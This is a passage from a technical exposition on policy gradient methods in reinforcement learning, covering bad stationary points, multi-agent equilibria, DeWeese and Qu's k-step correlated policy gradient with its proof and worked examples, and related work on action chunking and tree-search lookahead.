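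When agents see only part of the state, every equilibrium is still a stationary point, but some stationary points may not be equilibria. For example, Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem, treated as a one-player game, has a stationary point where the player could do better by making a large change of policy.

*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) studies an important exception. Each agent sees only its own state, which depends only on its own past states and actions, and can use a different rule in each period. If the agents' starting states are independent, an agent's own state carries no information about the others, so each agent again faces a fully observed problem when the other policies are fixed. The paper measures how poor an equilibrium can be by the *price of anarchy*, which compares the total reward at equilibrium with the best achievable. In DeWeese and Qu's example,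 the always-0 equilibrium earns about a quarter of the best reward.

Poor coverage can produce further bad equilibria. In a game that Peshkin and colleagues analyse, the first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. If the second agent's action there is close to random, the first agent prefers the safe branch. As in the two-period room example, the second agent then has no gradient to follow unless some runs start on the risky branch.

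Peshkin and colleagues also state that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any change by one agent makes the outcome worse, is a local optimum for gradient methods. For equilibria in the interior of the parameter space, their proof shows only that the gradient is zero, so such an equilibrium could be a saddle point, where the agents can improve the outcome by changing together. For example, suppose two agents are minimizing $x^2+y^2-3xy$ and each controls one variable. At $x=y=0$, changing either variable alone raises the function, but increasing both equally lowers it.

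Finding the best joint policy is even harder if agents may use their whole history of observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is hard for nondeterministic exponential time even with only two agents and a finite horizon, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance, whether or not P = NP.

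## Testing a policy for several steps at a time

The guarantees so far depend on the policy class, the costs or the starting distribution. DeWeese and Qu instead change only the objective that gradient descent lowers. Their *k-step policy gradient* draws a deterministic policy at random, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws again. In the two-state problem, a single random choice can produce several consecutive moves to the right, which almost never happen under ordinary policy gradient starting from the always-left policy.

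### Correlated policies

Let $D$ be a set of deterministic policies, such as all those that depend only on what the decision-maker observes. A *correlated policy* $\nu$ is a probability distribution over $D$. If the decision-maker draws a new policy from $\nu$ at every step, the result is an ordinary randomised policy. A correlated policy differs from a randomised one only when the decision-maker keeps each draw for more than one step.

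The *k-step value* $J_{\nu,k}(s)$ is the expected discounted total cost from state $s$ when a policy is drawn at times $0,k,2k,\dots$ and followed until the next draw. The *k-step Q-function* $Q_{\nu,k}(s,d)$ is the same cost when the policy for the first $k$ steps is $d$. Between draws, a policy's actions can still depend on the current state, as far as its observations allow.

Let $\eta_{\nu,k}$ be the discounted distribution of states at the start of a block:

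$$\eta_{\nu,k}(s)=(1-\gamma^k)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{ik}\Pr(s_{ik}=s).$$

If $\nu$ has parameters $\alpha$, and $J_{\nu,k}(\rho)$ is the average of the k-step value over the starting distribution, DeWeese and Qu's gradient theorem is

$$\nabla J_{\nu,k}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\sum_s\eta_{\nu,k}(s)\sum_{d\in D}\nu(d)\,Q_{\nu,k}(s,d)\,\nabla\log\nu(d).$$

With $k=1$ this is the ordinary policy gradient theorem. For larger $k$ the same theorem applies to a different decision process, in which each "action" is a whole block and the discount factor is $\gamma^k$. Long blocks make that discount factor small, so nearly all the cost depends on the first draw. As $k \to \infty$, the objective becomes the average of $J_d(\rho)$ over the draws, which is linear in the probabilities and has no bad local minima.

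### Blocks in the two-state problem

The set $D$ has two members here, always left and always right, and $\theta$ is the probability of drawing always right. Suppose $\gamma=0.8$, 40% of runs start in the right state, and $\theta=0$, so the policy always goes left. From the left state, moving right for $k$ steps costs 2 on the first step and nothing on the others. Always going left from the right state then costs 6, so the total discounted cost is $2+6\times0.8^k$, compared with 5 for always going left. From the right state, moving right for $k$ steps costs nothing, so the total is $6\times0.8^k$, compared with 6 for always going left.

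The gradient weights these differences by how often blocks start in each state. Under the always-left policy, only a run's first block can start on the right, so the right state has weight $0.4\,(1-0.8^k)$.

| $k$ | Blocks starting on the right | Change in cost from the left state | Change from the right state | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | +1.80 | −1.20 | +1.56 |
| 2 | 14.4% | +0.84 | −2.16 | +0.41 |
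| 3 | 19.5% | +0.07 | −2.93 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 23.6% | −0.54 | −3.54 | −1.25 |

The trap survives at $k=2$ and disappears at $k=3$, as in DeWeese and Qu's simulation. At $k=3$ a block of moves right still loses slightly from the left state, but the gain from the right state outweighs the loss. The full cost curves are

$$5.4+1.13\,\theta-5.33\,\theta^2\ \text{ for } k=2,\qquad 5.4-1.05\,\theta-3.15\,\theta^2\ \text{ for } k=3.$$

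The peak moves from $\theta=0.325$ to about 0.11 at $k=2$, and at $k=3$ the curve falls all the way to $\theta=1$. For very long blocks, the curve becomes the straight line $5.4-4.2\,\theta$.

Four-step blocks remove the trap for every starting distribution and every discount factor of at least 0.6. This includes starting all runs on the left, where separate parameters for the two states don't help.

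DeWeese and Qu also describe keeping $k$ separate policies, each with its own $\theta_i$, and cycling through them with independent draws. This does not remove the trap for any $k$, because each draw still controls only one action. At $\theta_1=\dots=\theta_k=0$, two moves right in one block still require two unlikely draws, so the gradient again reflects only single moves. One move right in the first period changes the total cost by $0.6\times1.8-0.4\times1.2=+0.6$ on average, and one in any later period also raises it.

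### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem allows $D$ to be any set of deterministic policies but requires $\nu$ to range over all distributions on it. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest one-step cost in absolute value. If the k-step cost is differentiable, every stationary point $\nu$ satisfies

$$\sum_{d\in D}\nu(d)\,J_d(\rho)-\min_{d\in D}J_d(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{8\gamma^k g_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the expected cost of drawing one policy from $\nu$ and using it permanently. A draw can cost more than this average but never less than the best policy in $D$, so the chance that its cost exceeds the best policy's by more than ten times the bound is at most 10%.

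For the proof, let $d^*$ be the cheapest policy in $D$. Because all distributions are allowed, the algorithm can shift probability directly from $\nu$ to $d^*$. A k-step version of the performance difference lemma gives the slope of the cost in that direction:

$$S=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\sum_s\eta_{\nu,k}(s)\big[Q_{\nu,k}(s,d^*)-J_{\nu,k}(s)\big].$$

At a stationary point $S$ cannot be negative. Two substitutions then turn the sum into a comparison of complete policies:

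- Replace the block-start distribution by the starting distribution $\rho$. The first block has weight $1-\gamma^k$, so the two distributions differ by at most $2\gamma^k$ in total. The bracket is at most $2g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which makes the error at most $4\gamma^kg_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- Replace $Q_{\nu,k}(s,d^*)$ by $J_{d^*}(s)$. Both follow $d^*$ for $k$ steps, so they can differ only afterwards, by at most $2\gamma^kg_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

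Hence $J_{\nu,k}(\rho)-J_{d^*}(\rho)\le6\gamma^kg_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Keeping the first draw permanently, instead of redrawing every $k$ steps, changes the cost by at most another $2\gamma^kg_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the factor of 8.

Away from stationary points, the same steps show that

$$J_{\nu,k}(\rho)-J_{d^*}(\rho)\le(1-\gamma^k)(-S)+\frac{6\gamma^kg_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This has the form of Sherman and colleagues' variational gradient dominance, but here it follows from the length of the blocks and needs no assumption about the cost surface. It takes the place of convexity in the standard analysis of gradient descent. If the k-step cost is smooth with constant $\beta$, projected gradient descent with step size $1/\beta$ reaches the bound above plus

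$$\frac{\beta}{2T}\,\|\nu^*-\nu_0\|^2$$

after $T$ steps, where $\nu_0$ is the initial distribution and $\nu^*$ puts all its probability on $d^*$.

DeWeese and Qu do not bound $\beta$, which can grow in proportion to the number of policies $N$ in $D$. Their theorem for mirror descent offers a way round this. With an entropy-based penalty and a uniform initial distribution, the extra term is at most $\beta'\ln N/T$, and differentiating the cost twice gives

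$$\beta'\le\frac{2\gamma^kg_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^k)^2}.$$

The number of iterations then grows only with the logarithm of $N$, although each iteration must still update $N$ probabilities.

### How long must a block be?

In the two-state problem $g_{\max}=2$, so the bound is $80\times0.8^k$. The two policies in $D$ cost 5.4 and 1.2, so no draw can be more than 4.2 above the best. The bound is 4.40 at $k=13$ and 3.52 at $k=14$, so it gives no information until $k=14$, where it guarantees only that the probability of always going right is at least 16%. Subtracting 1 from every cost halves $g_{\max}$ without changing any comparison between policies, and the bound then becomes informative at $k=11$.

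The gap widens with the horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, three-step blocks still remove the trap, but the original bound is uninformative until $k=277$. For any problem, two policies can differ by at most $2g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound can be informative only when $\gamma^k$ is below 1/4, which requires $k$ to be at least 7 at $\gamma=0.8$ and at least 138 at $\gamma=0.99$.

On the other hand, the bound contains no mismatch coefficient. Bhandari and Russo's five-state chain shows why this matters. Every run starts at the left end, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the always-left policy costs 10. A block of moves right that lasts at least four steps reaches the free state at the far end, and costs

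$$5.88+11.44\times0.9^k$$

in total, including the return. This falls below 10 at $k=10$, so the trap disappears even though no run starts anywhere else.

### The simulated examples

Besides the two-state problem, DeWeese and Qu analyse four small problems with deterministic dynamics and $\gamma=0.9$. One is the number-matching game, in which two agents settle on 0 when both should choose 1. In another, two agents on opposite sides of a wall can hold down either a pair of buttons near the wall or a more valuable pair at the far ends. They see each other only when both are next to the wall.

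The other two problems have complete policy classes but poor coverage. In the "moat" problem, an agent starts in the fourth of seven cells. The first cell gives a reward of 1 per period and the seventh gives 20, but the fifth and sixth each give a penalty of 3. In the last problem, an agent climbs a grid along one of two paths, and the better path begins with a small penalty.

| Problem | Cost in the trap | Best cost | $k$ reported by DeWeese and Qu | Smallest $k$ at which some policy helps |
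|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 5.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Matching numbers | −24.2 | −95.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Buttons | −41.7 | −152.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Moat | −7.3 | −140.7 | 6 | 3 |
| Two paths | −34.4 | −142.5 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is lower because DeWeese and Qu's figures for the four additional problems consider only a switch to the best policy and weight states by the ordinary occupancy measure instead of the block-start distribution. In the moat problem, the best policy goes right everywhere, which incurs a high cost from the first cell, where the trapped agent spends most of its time. With the correct weights, this switch already helps at $k=4$. A policy that goes left in the first three cells and right from the fourth onwards does better still. It changes nothing for blocks that start in the first three cells, and it lowers the cost from the fourth by 2.3 at $k=3$. The class is complete,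 so it contains this policy. In the button problem, a policy that stays at the inner buttons but heads for the far ends from everywhere else has the same advantage.

A longer block isn't always better than a shorter one. From the fourth cell, going right raises the cost by 4.1 at $k=1$ and by 9.8 at $k=2$, because a two-step block ends in the moat. A programmer who tried $k=2$ and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that longer blocks are useless.

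The trap in the matching game is also fragile when the agents draw a joint policy, much more so than when they draw their actions independently. Even at $k=1$, switching both agents to staying in their current states raises the weighted cost by only 0.017. The switch would lower the cost if 25% of runs, instead of 21%, started with both agents at 1 and correspondingly fewer started with different numbers.

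### The price of long blocks and large policy sets

The main practical difficulty is the size of $D$. A policy that chooses between two actions based on ten yes-or-no readings has 1,024 possible observations, so there are $2^{1024}$ deterministic policies, too many for any computer to store a probability for each. DeWeese and Qu suggest representing the distribution with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, but they do not test this. Their convergence theorems assume that the algorithm can search over all distributions on $D$. If the neural network can represent only some of them, bad stationary points become possible again.

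Some obstacle of this kind is unavoidable because finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete. The k-step objective has a simple shape because it is defined over a much larger space. When $D$ is small enough to list, it is simpler to simulate each policy and keep the best.

Long blocks also take a lot of computation to evaluate. With deterministic dynamics, one $k$-step simulation gives $Q_{\nu,k}(s,d)$ if the algorithm already has a good estimate of the cost-to-go from the final state. With random dynamics, the algorithm must average many simulations. As $k$ grows, the method approaches a full evaluation of every policy it draws.

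The guarantee compares the result only with deterministic policies, so there is a further loss when the best policy in the class is randomised. In Singh and colleagues' problem with two indistinguishable states, flipping a coin in every period gives a cost of 0 per period, while either deterministic policy gives 0.9. Drawing one policy and keeping it therefore gives a cost of 0.9, whatever the k-step method has learned. Drawing again in every period would avoid the loss here, but in general the theorem does not cover that use of $\nu$.

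### Action chunking

Roboticists use a related technique called *action chunking*, in which a policy chooses a short sequence of actions at once and carries it out without reacting to what happens meanwhile. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) combined it with Q-learning for simulated robot arms that first learn from recorded data and then practise. They wanted to improve exploration and learn values faster, not to remove local optima. On 25 manipulation tasks, the average success rate after practice was 86% with five-action chunks and 63% when the same algorithm chose one action at a time.

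*SEAR* (2026) defines the Q-function for a chunk, apart from an entropy bonus, as the expected return from carrying out the chunk and then following the chunking policy. This resembles DeWeese and Qu's Q-function, but a chunk fixes the actions, whereas a k-step block fixes the policy, which can still react to new observations.

Neither is always better. In Singh and colleagues' problem, the two-action chunk "A, then B" alternates between the states and has a per-period cost of −0.9, which no fixed blind policy can match. But when the dynamics are random, ignoring new observations can be costly. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, prove a tight bound on this loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and replaying an optimal policy's action sequences blindly changes the distribution of later states by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. The best policy that uses chunks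 of length $h$ then loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^h\big)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $h=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 17, out of a maximum return of 100. If the dynamics are deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so chunking loses no return.

Experiments also show that chunks can be too long. On one group of tasks, Li, Zhou and Levine found that performance improved as chunks grew to 10 actions, was worse at 25, and that no attempts succeeded at 50. They suspect that with long chunks the policy reacts too slowly, or that long chunks are too hard for the network to learn. Li, Park and Levine therefore estimate values for long chunks but train the policy to produce only the first part of each. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the length. It compares the estimated values of a chunk's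 opening segments and, after training, carries out the best one. DeWeese and Qu's method still needs a similar rule for choosing $k$.

### One draw per run, or a search over actions

*Parameter-based exploration* is at the opposite extreme from a draw at every step, because it draws the parameters of a deterministic policy once per run. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the common practice of learning with such noise and then switching it off. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ parameters, and the return changes by at most $L$ times the distance between parameter settings, then switching the noise off at the setting that performs best with it gives a policy at most $2L\sqrt n\,\sigma$ worse than the best deterministic one.

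But drawing once per run does not by itself remove traps, because the noise stays close to one parameter setting. DeWeese and Qu's distribution, by contrast, can put probability on any policy in $D$. Montenegro and colleagues' convergence theorem therefore assumes a form of gradient dominance that limits how bad a local optimum can be. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to constrained problems and makes a similar assumption.

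Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, look ahead without holding any draw fixed. They replace the Q-function in the gradient with the value of following the best plan for the next $m$ actions and the current policy after that. For complete classes, they prove that the set of stationary points can only shrink as $m$ grows, and that only optimal policies remain stationary at every depth $m$. They leave open whether some finite depth is always enough, and they give no convergence rate.

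In the two-state problem with its shared parameter, this update escapes the local optimum at $m=2$, where it covers three moves in all. But the lookahead may rely on plans that no policy in a restricted class can carry out. For the cyclist who never checks the tyre and starts with a firm one, deep lookahead drives the probability of pumping to zero, although the best policy in the class pumps with probability 0.08. This happens because the lookahead is computed as if the cyclist will know on later evenings whether the tyre is soft.
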